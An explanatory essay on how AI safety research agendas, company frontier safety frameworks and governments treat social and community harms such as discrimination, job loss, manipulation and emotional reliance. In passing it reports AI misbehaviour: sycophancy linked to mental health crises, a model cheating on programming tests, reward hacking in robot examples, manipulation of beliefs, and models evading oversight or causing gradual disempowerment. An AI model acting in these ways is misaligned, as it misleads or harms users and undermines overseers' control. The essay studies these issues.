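# How AI alignment and safety research treats harms to communities and society

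## What are social and community harms, and what do alignment and safety research try to do?

AI alignment is research on making AI systems act as people intend or value. People disagree about whose intentions and values should count, and the usual definitions do not settle the question. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, define alignment as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. They add that these may belong to developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. For example, a chatbot that sells loans for a bank can do exactly what the bank wants while steering borrowers towards debts they cannot repay, and whether it counts as aligned depends on whose intentions are used to judge it.

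AI safety is research on preventing harm from AI. Many people in the field use the term more narrowly, for research on preventing harm from misuse, from misalignment (a system acting against human intentions or values) or from loss of control of highly capable systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, found both senses in use, sometimes on the same page. Wikipedia's entry, which they quote, defines the field as preventing accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then describes it as particularly concerned with existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival. Which sense the field should adopt remains contested.

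AI ethics research studies discrimination, accountability, privacy and unjust burdens from AI. Its main conferences are FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency) and AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society). The subjects of published papers show roughly how far apart AI ethics and AI safety are. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which covers 2020 to 2025, reports that fairness stayed near 40% of ethics papers and privacy near 22%. The subjects of safety papers changed more. Work on understanding models, including their inner workings, fell from 55.9% of safety papers to 32.5%, while robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling, which concern ways to attack or control a model, together rose from 18% to 60%.

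AI safety and AI ethics research both took shape from the mid-2010s but grew out of different worries, according to Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) in *Studying People to Study AI*. Safety research began with the fear, which Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky did most to spread, that a machine more intelligent than people could escape their control and end the human species. A 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned this fear into engineering questions, such as how to stop a system from earning a high score in a way its designers didn't want. Ethics research began with systems already in use. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) points to *Machine Bias*, an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica that exposed racial inequalities in software courts used in pretrial detention, and to a workshop on fairness that grew into the FAccT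 conference. When a system fails, safety researchers tend to look for a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers tend to look for an old inequity that the system has absorbed and spread. *Mind the Gap!* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field, although just over half of the researchers with two or more papers in the sample had work that matched both fields' keywords.

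### Five kinds of harm

Social harm is harm that AI causes to people through social relations or institutions, such as discrimination, lost work or degraded public debate. A community harm is a social harm that falls on a group as a group, such as the speakers of a dialect, the workers in a trade or the residents of a place. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) reviews 172 articles and frameworks and sorts the harms they describe into five kinds.

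Allocative harm is the unfair distribution of jobs, credit, care or other goods. For example, a recruitment system might rank men's CVs above those of equally qualified women. Shelby and colleagues divide this harm into lost opportunities and lost money, which often occur together.

Representational harm means demeaning, stereotyping or erasing a group. One example is an image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" that disproportionately returns pictures of Black women. The results present one group's ordinary appearance as a fault to anyone who sees them, even though the search itself denies nobody a job.

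A quality-of-service harm occurs when a system works less well for some people than for others. In one study of automatic speech recognition, systems made about 35 errors per hundred words for Black speakers and 19 for white speakers. Part of the harm is the extra work of getting a usable answer. Users told researchers that they changed the way they talked to get one, and some said the experience reminded them that the designers had other people in mind.

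Interpersonal harm occurs when a system damages relations between people or a person's sense of control over their own life. For example, a man might use an image generator to make sexual pictures of a former partner. Interpersonal harm also includes invasions of privacy, loss of agency, and damage to health and well-being. Emotional dependence on a chatbot would presumably belong here too, but the researchers had little occasion to consider it because they finished charting their sources in July 2022, some months before ChatGPT appeared.

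Social-system harm, the broadest of the five types, is damage to the institutions and shared conditions people rely on: public information, culture, politics, the economy, and the natural environment. For example, automated accounts can give voters a false impression of mass agreement. People often feel this kind of harm indirectly and late, and it need not result from any single error by a system.

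The categories overlap in practice. A speech recogniser that works poorly with an accent is a nuisance at home. If an employer uses the same software to process video applications, an applicant may be rejected because of its errors, and a quality-of-service harm becomes an allocative one.

The taxonomy by Shelby and colleagues works well as a list of harms to look for, but it does not measure how common each one is. "Allocative harm" and "representational harm" were among the search terms, which partly explains their prominence. The researchers grouped 11 themes from their reading under allocative harm and 10 under quality-of-service harm, but 66 under interpersonal harm and 68 under social-system harm, which suggests that the vocabulary for the last two was much less settled. They acknowledge that their sources lean towards European and Western views and leave out most of what community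 campaigners have written.

### Who bears the harm

One can also sort harms by who suffers them. In *Beyond the individual*, Smuha (2021), a legal scholar at KU Leuven, defines harm as a wrongful setback to an interest and distinguishes individual, collective and societal harm by whose interest is set back. A biased facial recognition system can cause all three. A man whom the police wrongly stop because of a false match suffers individual harm. Collective harm is the sum of similar injuries to everyone in his position, even if they have never met. Societal harm is a setback to an interest that everyone shares, including a white resident who never passes the camera. Here, it is the interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally.

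Smuha's collective harm is the sum of harms to individuals, so it does not quite capture community harm. If the speakers of a dialect stop using it whenever they talk to a machine, their children grow up hearing less of it. Each speaker may lose very little, but the group loses part of a shared language, which only a group can have.

The loss of public trust in evidence is an example of a societal harm in which no individual suffers a large injury. Suppose convincing fake recordings become common. A viewer who believes one for an afternoon and then reads the correction loses almost nothing, and most viewers never learn that a clip fooled them. But after thousands of such clips, people grow wary of recordings in general. A genuine video of an official taking a bribe is then much less convincing, because the official can call it a fake and many people will think he may be right. This loss of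 trust affects even people who never saw a fake, years after the first ones circulated.

Someone who wanted to take such a matter to court would face several obstacles. Smuha describes a threshold problem, in which the individual's injury is too small to justify the cost of a challenge, and a knowledge gap problem, in which people do not notice the injury or cannot prove what caused it. She also describes an egocentrism problem, in which people consent to a practice because they benefit from it, regardless of the effects on others, as when they hand over personal data for a free service. The harm also comes from many people repeating an act, as when trust in recordings is destroyed by many people's fakes rather than any one person's.

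Smuha compares AI's societal harms to pollution. One discharge into a river may be almost harmless, but years of discharges by many firms pollute it for people in neighboring countries and for the next generation. European environmental law therefore lets members of the public demand information and challenge official decisions without first proving that they were harmed themselves, and she proposes similar rights for AI.

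Smuha's practical point is that a legal system that acts only when one person can demonstrate an injury will miss the total harm. This holds even if, as a sceptic might argue, a societal harm is only a great many small individual harms, some of them still to come. The sceptic may well be right philosophically, although this conflicts with Smuha's view that society's interest goes beyond the sum of individual interests.

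### Time, scale and source

People arguing about which harms deserve attention often conflate three questions. Is the harm happening now or still to come? Is it small or catastrophic? Does it come from the model's behaviour or from how people build and use the model?

Dividing the subject into "near-term" and "long-term" issues encourages the confusion. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) argue that these labels combine four separate matters: how advanced the AI system is, how far off its effects are, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. They give an example of how relying on the labels alone can confuse a debate. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni disputed Bostrom's warning about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts did not expect such systems soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never depended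 on such systems arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom actually disagreed about how important and how tractable it was to work on the problem now.

A harm can be both present and large. People already use generative AI for scams, blackmail and making sexual images of people without their consent. Each case is small on the scale of a society, but Bengio and colleagues put the weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more. If, for illustration, one user in ten thousand misused them in this way, that would be at least 70,000 people a week. Bengio and colleagues consider it well documented that these harms occur, but find limited systematic data on how common or severe they are. The extent of a present harm can therefore be uncertain, which is another reason to separate how certain a harm is from when it occurs.

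A future harm can also be local. Suppose a town's largest employer is a call centre, and in five years the company hands the calls to an AI system. Several hundred people lose their jobs, the shops they used lose business, and the country's employment figures barely change. For the town, this would be a very serious community harm, but it would not be a catastrophic risk, a term that covers harm on a very large scale, up to human extinction.

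A system that exists today may do its worst damage much later. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether the injustices that current algorithms perpetuate could create inequalities that last for generations or become permanent. Research on that possibility concerns current technology and distant effects, and people tend to overlook it when they use "long-term" to mean "about superintelligence".

The source of the harm is a separate matter again. In the call-centre case the model may work perfectly; the harm comes from a decision about its use. Other harms come from the way developers build a system, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini mention two that arise during training: damage to the environment, and harm to the workers who process the data. Both occur before the finished model has answered a single question. A system that deceives its operators in pursuit of some goal is a different case, because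 there the fault lies in what the model does. Bengio and colleagues group risks roughly along these lines, as malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Systemic risk, in the general sense, arises from the spread of AI through society, beyond any one model's output, and they place effects on jobs and on human autonomy under it. (European Union law has its own definition of the term.)

The harm from any of these sources can be small or large. A malfunction may inconvenience one person or, in the scenarios that most worry safety researchers, put a system beyond anyone's control. The remedy depends partly on the source. More training may stop a model from insulting a minority, but it will not restore the call-centre workers' wages. It will also do little for a welfare office whose staff approve an algorithm's decisions because they lack the knowledge to question them, a situation that Smuha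 counts as a threat to the rule of law.

Much of the work on a model's behaviour relies on a few standard techniques. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems. One example would be a set of recordings from speakers of several dialects, scored by word error rate. In red-teaming, testers pose as malicious users and try to get a model to produce harmful output, such as hate speech or instructions for making a dangerous chemical. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model towards the answers that human raters prefer. Developers find it useful because people can judge an answer to a complicated language task more easily than they can write a good one. Bo and colleagues remark that RLHF is the field's most established way of involving people, and that it treats them as a training signal rather than as the subject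 of the research.

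## Where do research agendas place social harms?

A research agenda lists the problems that researchers want their field to work on next. Students use agendas to find projects, and funders use them to judge what belongs to the field. An agenda can make social harm part of the problem it defines, give it a separate chapter, mention it briefly as a motive, or leave it out. Since 2016, the main safety agendas have made social harms more central, some more than others, moving them from a list of neighbouring topics to a chapter. Sexual deepfakes and harm to chatbot users' mental health now have their own research priorities, while job losses and inequality appear mostly as effects that need measuring.

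### Accidents and long tails

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), the best-known early agenda, is about accidents, which it defines as unintended harm from badly designed systems. It uses an imaginary office-cleaning robot to illustrate five problems. The robot might knock over a vase because the direct route is quicker, or switch off its own vision so that it finds no mess to clean. It might throw away somebody's phone because checking every object with the staff takes too long. It might put a wet mop in an electrical socket while trying out mopping strategies, and habits it learned in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor.

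In "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", Amodei and colleagues write that they "strongly support work on privacy, security, fairness, economics, and policy", but the paper is about "another class of problem", accidents in machine-learning systems. It lists the other topics near the end, under the heading "Related Problems in Safety", with a line on each. For fairness, the question is how to make sure that machine-learning systems don't discriminate, and for policy, it is how to predict and respond to the technology's economic and social consequences. So the paper leaves social harms out of its research programme but still counts them as safety problems. Amodei and colleagues call them urgent and expect them to overlap with accidents.

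Amodei and colleagues propose training a speech recogniser on standard recordings and then testing whether its confidence scores match its accuracy on noisy or accented speech. The experiment overlaps with research on quality-of-service harm, where a recogniser that fails some speakers more than others is a familiar case. Amodei and colleagues, however, treat an accent as a change in the data, like background noise. A recogniser that flagged doubtful transcripts would help an employer screening video applications see which ones to distrust. But if most of those transcripts came from one group of applicants, the employer would not find out unless somebody also recorded which group each speaker belonged to.

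Amodei and colleagues also expect systems that only give people a recommendation to have "relatively limited potential to cause harm", compared with systems that control machinery directly. This assumption suits robots better than institutions. The pretrial software that ProPublica investigated only gave courts a score, but a judge who follows the score can keep someone in jail.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches three of the five problems in the 2016 framework to one real system each and looks for difficulties that the framework fails to address. This is a fair test because the framework's categories sort problems by where in the design process something went wrong. A harm that begins after the design is finished, when a court or an employer decides how to use the system, has no obvious place among them.

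Five years later, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) widened the subject. Two of its four authors had also worked on the 2016 paper. It defines safety research as work to make the adoption of machine learning (ML) more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". This definition would include almost any social harm, but the emphasis on long-tail risks directs attention to rare events with very large effects, such as the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading systems wiped a trillion dollars off share values within minutes. A recruitment system that routinely marks down women's CVs is not a tail event, because the harm is not rare.

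Social harm appears in the 2021 agenda as a motive for research. Hendrycks and colleagues want better detection of unusual behaviour partly because malicious users may turn AI to social manipulation, and they want truthful models partly to stop the spread of misinformation. Their four problem areas are robustness, monitoring, alignment and "systemic safety". *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) credits them with a wider scope than the 2016 agenda because they include systemic safety. But they use "systemic" for risks to the way people handle AI systems, with a cyberattack as their example, while Bengio and colleagues include effects on jobs among the systemic risks in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

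### From a list of neighbours to a chapter

By 2024 at least one major agenda had made social questions a main category alongside technical ones. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) sorts 18 challenges into three categories: scientific understanding of the models, methods of development and deployment, and "sociotechnical challenges". A sociotechnical approach treats the people, organisations and rules around a model as part of the system under study. The paper includes more than 200 research questions and classes the sociotechnical ones as alignment and safety research.

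*Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, 2025) goes further and makes society part of its framing. It notes that people who assess AI risks disagree about priorities and solutions, and it looks for work that several camps could support. Its proposals view AI systems as "embedded in larger sociotechnical systems" and address the harms of current and future AI together, so a social harm does not have to qualify separately as a safety issue. Its coauthors include David Krueger, who also helped write the 2024 agenda, and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, whose analysis with Jacqueline Harding of the word "safety" was discussed earlier.

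Bengio and colleagues also leave room for social harm by grouping risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Under this grouping, job losses can count as a safety matter even if no model malfunctions. Defining safety as the prevention of accidents would have excluded them.

The broadest attempt at an agreed agenda came out of Singapore. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) followed a meeting of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, and a committee of eight, among them Bengio and Stuart Russell, prepared the draft from earlier agendas. After a second meeting in May 2026, Casper, Mindermann and colleagues (2026) updated it as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Both editions cover technical safety research and exclude research on AI policy. (Anthropic's 2025 *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety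 Research Directions*, which the 2026 edition cites for work on how models acquire personas, has the same restriction in its title.)

Within that boundary, the 2025 edition calls for field tests, which study AI's effects on real people outside the laboratory. The subjects it lists for these tests are deepfakes, labour, inequality, market concentration, misinformation, polarisation, privacy, mental health and education. The list does not mention discrimination by name, and inequality is the closest item. The edition also has a short subsection on societal resilience, under the heading of control.

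Casper and colleagues promoted societal resilience to a fourth main part of the agenda because the growth in misuse and malfunctions had convinced them that prevention alone was not enough. Their listed goals are defences against biological, chemical, cyber and deepfake threats, better incident reporting, public understanding of AI, and institutions that can recover from disruption. These goals protect society against shocks, but a lending system that rejects applicants from one neighbourhood causes no shock, and nobody would report an incident. A society could therefore become much more resilient in this sense without helping the people who were refused loans.

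| Agenda | Words that set the boundary | Place of social harm |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | "another class of problem" | Excluded. Fairness, privacy and economic effects are related topics |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021 | "long-term and long-tail risks" | A passing motive, mainly manipulation and misinformation |
| Anwar and colleagues, 2024 | "sociotechnical challenges" | One of three categories |
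| Curtis and colleagues, 2025 | "embedded in larger sociotechnical systems" | Part of the definition |
| Singapore Consensus, 2025 | "technical AI safety research" | Subjects for field tests, including labour, inequality and privacy. No policy research |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | "systemic risks" | One of three groups of risk, including effects on jobs and autonomy |
| Casper and colleagues, 2026 | "AI policy research is out of scope" | A chapter on resilience. Priorities for sexual images and mental health, but none for discrimination or lost work |

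### Which social harms get research of their own

Casper and colleagues translate their technical priorities into seven areas for policymakers. Five are cyber misuse, biological and chemical security, AI agents in the economy, open-weight models (which anyone can download and alter), and loss of control. The other two are social harms in the ordinary sense. One covers child safety and image-based abuse, and the other covers mental health and consumer protection. The area on agents in the economy deals with whether agents are reliable and secure enough for businesses to adopt them, not with employment.

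The mental health area shows how a social harm can enter a research agenda. Both editions describe sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to agree with its user. If developers reward a model for answers that users approve of, it can learn to pander to users' opinions. The 2025 edition treats this as a minor example of a badly specified objective, alongside a system that cheated on its programming tests. A year later, Casper and colleagues write that the behaviour has led to psychosis, mental health crises and suicide. They recommend methods to measure and prevent sycophancy, trials of mental health effects with gradual release modelled on clinical trials, and monitoring to find vulnerable users.

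The mechanism was the same in both years. By 2026, deaths had been reported, and the field already had a technical description of what might have gone wrong. It is less clear how strongly the evidence supports a link to the deaths. Elsewhere, Casper and colleagues write only that language models "have been involved in" suicides. This is the safer claim, because it is hard to know what a vulnerable person would have done without the chatbot.

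Sexual deepfakes also have visible victims and give engineers something to work on. Casper and colleagues cite an estimate that photorealistic AI videos appearing to show child sexual abuse rose by more than 26,000% between 2024 and 2025. A percentage that large probably reflects a very low starting figure. They also cite a better guide to the extent of the harm, Unicef's finding that 1.2 million children in 11 countries reported that someone had turned their images into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year. Developers can filter abusive material out of the training data, try to remove the model's ability to undress people in photographs, and build tools that detect the results. Casper and colleagues consider this science comparatively mature and think the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt it.

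Engineers cannot prevent job losses by filtering something out, because the ability that puts call-centre staff out of work is the one the call centre's owner is paying for. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that researchers struggle to study and forecast diffuse effects on education, labour, equality and political radicalisation. They recommend working to understand these effects better and studying which "levers governments and companies can use". Studying those levers seems to require the policy research that the same document places out of scope.

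The 2026 agenda places damage to institutions under loss of control. There, Casper and colleagues discuss gradual disempowerment, a process in which AI systems slowly gain economic, cultural and governmental influence until people can no longer steer their own institutions. They want research on how to keep meaningful human control. A welfare office whose staff approve an algorithm's decisions without understanding them looks like a small, present-day case of this process. Such cases would be a natural starting point for research, but the agenda mainly covers disempowerment across society as a whole.

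The 2026 edition comes closest to addressing discrimination when it discusses pluralistic alignment, which tries to serve or represent differing values. The 2025 edition called disagreement over how AI should behave a "fundamentally unsolvable problem" and pointed to voting as a way that human institutions manage it. Casper and colleagues keep that view and add a warning against "pluralism washing". A developer might carefully collect and average opinions from many groups while the system still works badly for one of them, or while that group has no say in whether anyone uses the system on its members. Casper and colleagues accept that technical methods fail to address such problems of bias and power and can distract from them, but they set no research priority for those problems in that passage.

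The two editions discuss the study of society in general more openly. The 2025 edition described forecasting AI's social effects as central to risk assessment and very difficult. The 2026 edition adds that current research has "greatly under-emphasized" this work. One study that Casper and colleagues cite suggests that some of it could be done with few resources. Researchers examined posts on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT and found sharp rises in talk of attachment and emotional dependence nearly six months before the mainstream press reported on it. The counts can't establish how common dependence is, because people choose whether to post, but they would have given a safety team early warning.

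### Why the boundaries fell where they did

The simplest reason the agendas give for their choice of problems is tractability, or how readily a researcher can make progress on a problem. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", by Amodei and colleagues, looks for problems "ready for experimentation today". A student with a simulator can build an agent that earns reward without doing the intended task and test a remedy within a few months, whereas finding out whether AI has lowered wages in a trade takes employers' records, a comparison group and years of waiting.

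Fairness was probably treated this way because other people were already working on it. Amodei and colleagues could cite six papers on discrimination, whereas problems such as reward hacking had received little study. Tractability doesn't explain the treatment, since a gap in error rates between two groups of speakers is easy to measure.

The argument from neglectedness holds that one more researcher achieves more where few others are working. Hendrycks and colleagues rated research problems on three factors that affect the likely impact of further work, and discussed how neglected and how feasible the problems were. They also argue that the market leaves severe accidents neglected, because companies have some reason to make a product work under ordinary conditions, but competition pushes them to cut corners on preventing rare disasters. Boeing, for example, hurried the design of the 737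 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people.

The market argument also applies to many social harms. The customer for a hiring system is the employer, not the applicant, and the employer may never find out that the system wrongly rejected someone. Neglect also changes over time. If Casper and colleagues are right that research under-emphasises AI's effects on society, the reasoning that once kept those effects out of safety agendas now supports including them.

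The third reason is scale. Hendrycks and colleagues write that "when especially severe accidents happen, everyone loses," with disasters like Chernobyl in mind. Anyone who thinks that AI could cause human extinction will find it difficult to put a biased loan system first. Hendrycks and colleagues also give a more specific rule for choosing problems: they focus on cases where greater capabilities can be expected to make safety worse, or where problems will otherwise become harder within the decade. Some quality-of-service harms might not meet this rule, if better speech recognisers make fewer mistakes with everybody. Job loss should meet it easily, because a more capable system can take over more jobs. Yet they define none of their four problem areas in terms of job loss, so their stated criteria can't fully explain which problems they chose.

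A sociological account may fill part of the gap. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues study the community that produced much of this research, including its epistemic culture, the shared habits by which a group decides what counts as knowledge and which questions are worth answering. They trace the community to three ideas that brought several groups together: existential risk, AI safety, and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers. These ideas spread through careers advice, web forums, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions.

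Such channels could favour some harms over others. An adviser who compares careers by scale, neglect and tractability would send graduates towards the problems that score well on all three. Forecasters need questions with a definite answer by a certain date. They can ask when a machine will match people at a given set of tasks, but the slow decline of a dialect has no such date. A prize jury needs entries that it can rank. These effects could arise without anyone being hostile to work on discrimination. Ahmed and colleagues describe this community in depth but give less attention to the parallel communities that work on present-day harms. Their study can therefore make the explanation plausible but can't test it by comparison.

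The network is visible in the documents' acknowledgements and affiliations. Amodei and colleagues thank Toby Ord and Holden Karnofsky, both leading figures in effective altruism. They also report that one author had a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Ten years later, at least seven people credited in the 2026 Singapore Consensus list the same institute as an affiliation.

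Such ties prove that people knew each other, but influence is harder to show. Amodei and colleagues distanced themselves from the community's most dramatic concerns, arguing that talk of superintelligence could become needlessly speculative and that practical problems with existing methods were a better subject. The 2026 list of contributors also includes people from the United Nations Development Programme and the Partnership on AI.

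The boundary may come partly from an older view of where the danger lies. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* cites a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that machines might come to dominate people as they grew more capable. If the risk comes from the machine itself, however people use it, then researchers would naturally study the machine. Current practice fits this view fairly well. Both Singapore editions observe that much safety research in effect takes alignment to mean "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". By that definition, a hiring system that reproduces an employer's preference for men would count as aligned if the employer intended it to.

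Where the researchers worked probably mattered too. According to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, people worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside universities, avoiding academia's problems but perhaps losing some of its strengths. At a university, they would have had colleagues in labour economics, sociology and law, some of whom had spent years studying what happens to a town when its main employer leaves.

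## Which harms do companies and governments act on?

Companies and governments make more consequential choices about harms than researchers do. They decide which test results can delay a product and which projects get public money, whereas researchers can still study a harm that others leave out of their agendas. Many of the companies that build the most capable models set out their choices in a frontier safety framework, a published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, lists twelve companies with such a policy, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft. Several of the twelve have since revised their policies.

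### How a frontier safety framework works

A framework connects a named risk to a capability threshold, a test and a required safeguard. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), one risk is that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it. The test questions cover five stages, from the first idea for a weapon to the release of the agent.

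If the scores pass a level that OpenAI set in advance, an internal Safety Advisory Group can recommend deeper checks, such as laboratory studies, or conclude that the model has crossed the threshold. In that case, OpenAI commits not to release the model until its safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model reaches a second threshold, "Critical", if it could help an expert develop a dangerous new agent or make one without human help. OpenAI promises to halt development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards.

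A risk threshold can prompt a company to do a lot of work. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework after its model Astra neared the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company had also introduced new monitoring, with a computing overhead of about 20%.

OpenAI's framework requires no action on a harm for which it sets no threshold. Suppose a test before release shows that a chatbot advises women to ask for lower salaries than equally qualified men. OpenAI could fix the problem, and it does study bias in its products, but the framework would not require it to delay the release. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has an equivalent rule, which states that a model that reaches no threshold "will be deemed to pose an acceptable level of risk" for further development and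 deployment.

Google's use of "acceptable" here refers to severe and significant risks, and it handles other risks under separate responsibility practices. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the latest version, criticises the framework for still relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability. Outsiders have even less basis for checking that judgement when there is no threshold to compare a test result with.

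OpenAI explains its choice of risks more fully than Google does. It tracks a capability only if the resulting risk meets five criteria:

- There is a plausible path from the capability to the harm.
- Tests can measure capabilities that closely track the potential for harm.
- The harm could be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
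- The outcome is "net new", meaning that nobody could have brought it about in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost with the tools of 2021.
- People would feel the harm immediately, or there would be no feasible way to remedy it.

Discrimination in lending does not clearly meet the fourth criterion, because banks discriminated long before 2021. A critic could reply that the criterion allows for harms that are new in scale, such as one model screening applicants for hundreds of banks. The bigger obstacle is that the harm accumulates slowly. Each refused loan is a small loss that a court or regulator can in principle put right, so the harm is neither severe all at once nor beyond remedy.

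A harm can be very large and still not meet OpenAI's criteria, as job losses show. If a million people each lost wages of $50,000 a year, the total would reach $200 billion in four years. Some of this is arguably a transfer to employers, who save the wages, rather than damage. But even if OpenAI counted every dollar, the losses would probably fail the fifth criterion, because they would build up over years and governments could soften them with income support.

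OpenAI says it set a high threshold so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size. This is reasonable for a policy whose strongest remedy is to stop developing a model. If every biased answer could trigger that remedy, the company would either never release anything or learn to ignore its own rules. But a harm made up of millions of small injuries may never meet the threshold on any particular day, however large the total grows.

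Two of the companies on METR's list address social harm more than the others do. NVIDIA, the chipmaker, includes unlawful discrimination at scale among its risks, and Cohere, which sells models to businesses, includes harm that arises in ordinary use, without an attacker. A company can therefore name discrimination within the format, but it still has to choose a threshold. It is much harder to say how much discrimination should stop a release than to say that a model must not help build a weapon.

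### Persuasion and emotional reliance

In April 2025, OpenAI stopped testing its models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company chose to restrict political campaigning and lobbying through its terms of service and to look for violations once people were using the models. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit the framework's criteria and that many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It mentioned its work on provenance standards and state laws, which help people find out where content came from.

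OpenAI stressed the definition of severe harm and didn't assess persuasion against each of the five criteria. A propaganda campaign that swung an election might kill nobody and cause no damage measurable in money. But it would be very hard to reverse, so the fifth criterion could favour including it.

People worried about society and people worried about catastrophe both objected to the change. Oren Etzioni, who had disputed Bostrom's warning about superhuman AI and later founded an organisation to fight manipulated media, told Goldman and Kahn that it looked like a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several policy institutes, argued that the decision ignored context, since persuasion could be extremely dangerous to children, people who know little about AI, and people living under authoritarian governments. Writers on AI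 safety also objected, including the commentator thezvi, who complained in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key risk areas.

An AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI defended the decision to Goldman and Kahn, speaking anonymously. He thought that terms of service were a reasonable way to deal with disinformation, and that persuasion was hard to test before release and less clearly harmful than help with a weapon or a cyberattack. There is evidence for the last point, since researchers at Cornell and MIT found that conversations with a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories. The same persuasive ability could presumably also spread such theories.

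In September 2025, five months after OpenAI's decision, Google DeepMind (2025) did the opposite and added a threshold for harmful manipulation. Google kept the threshold in its April 2026 version and labeled it exploratory. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations over the course of its interactions, in ways that would reasonably be expected to cause harm on a severe scale. When Axios asked what the company was doing about the danger, a representative pointed to a new set of tests with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

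Google DeepMind (2026) has since described how such a test works. Researchers first measure what each participant thinks about a subject. They assign people at random to one of three groups, which use no AI, a model with no explicit instruction to steer them, or a model with that instruction. Afterwards they measure the participants' attitudes again, give them a chance to act on their views, and explain the purpose of the experiment. The test measures both how well a model manipulates people and how readily it tries to.

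This partly answers the claim that persuasion is too hard to test before release. An experiment can show that a model changes opinions in a laboratory, but it is less clear how far such a result applies to an election, where voters also hear from friends, newspapers and rival campaigns. OpenAI's second criterion requires a test that closely tracks the potential for severe harm, and a test that measures a shift in attitudes during one conversation may not meet it. Google has responded by keeping the threshold while acknowledging that it may change substantially.

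OpenAI and Google both think society can partly defend itself against manipulation by AI. OpenAI treats this as a reason to handle persuasion outside its framework. Google keeps the risk in its framework, but thinks that security measures that would seriously hold back innovation are harder to justify because harm from manipulation develops more slowly than other harms and social defences are possible. Even so, it recommends the same security level as for models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks.

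Google's 2026 revision also introduced lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. So far these cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and models that can evade human oversight. Google has not set a lower threshold for manipulation, although one would seem to suit a harm that often falls short of catastrophe. Google says it may add more as its analysis develops.

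OpenAI's alternative, watching how people use a released model, works better for some kinds of manipulation than others. Investigators can look for the accounts and patterns of activity involved in an influence operation, but there are no such signs when a model gradually makes its own users dependent on it, because no one is misusing it. OpenAI tries to deal with this partly through its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, which prohibits manipulating users' political views. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the company reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, including human agency, and acknowledged that its models did not yet fully reflect them.

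In April 2025, OpenAI mentioned emotional well-being only as something it studied outside its Preparedness Framework. In late 2025, it announced that it would add emotional reliance on chatbots to the routine safety tests it runs on new models. This was a real change because routine tests let staff see whether each new model is worse than the last. But emotional reliance still has no threshold in the Preparedness Framework, so a bad result doesn't trigger the framework's rule against release.

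The two decisions seem less inconsistent if one considers what OpenAI can do about each harm, and not only that both involve a chatbot influencing people. OpenAI can train the model to reply differently when a lonely user calls it their only friend, and can test whether the training worked. With propaganda, each message may look like ordinary political writing, and the harm depends on who sends it, to how many people, and under what name, which a test of the model's replies can't reveal.

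### Where governments drew the line

The UK founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models and advise ministers. On 14 February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The stated aim was to concentrate on the most serious risks, especially those with security implications.

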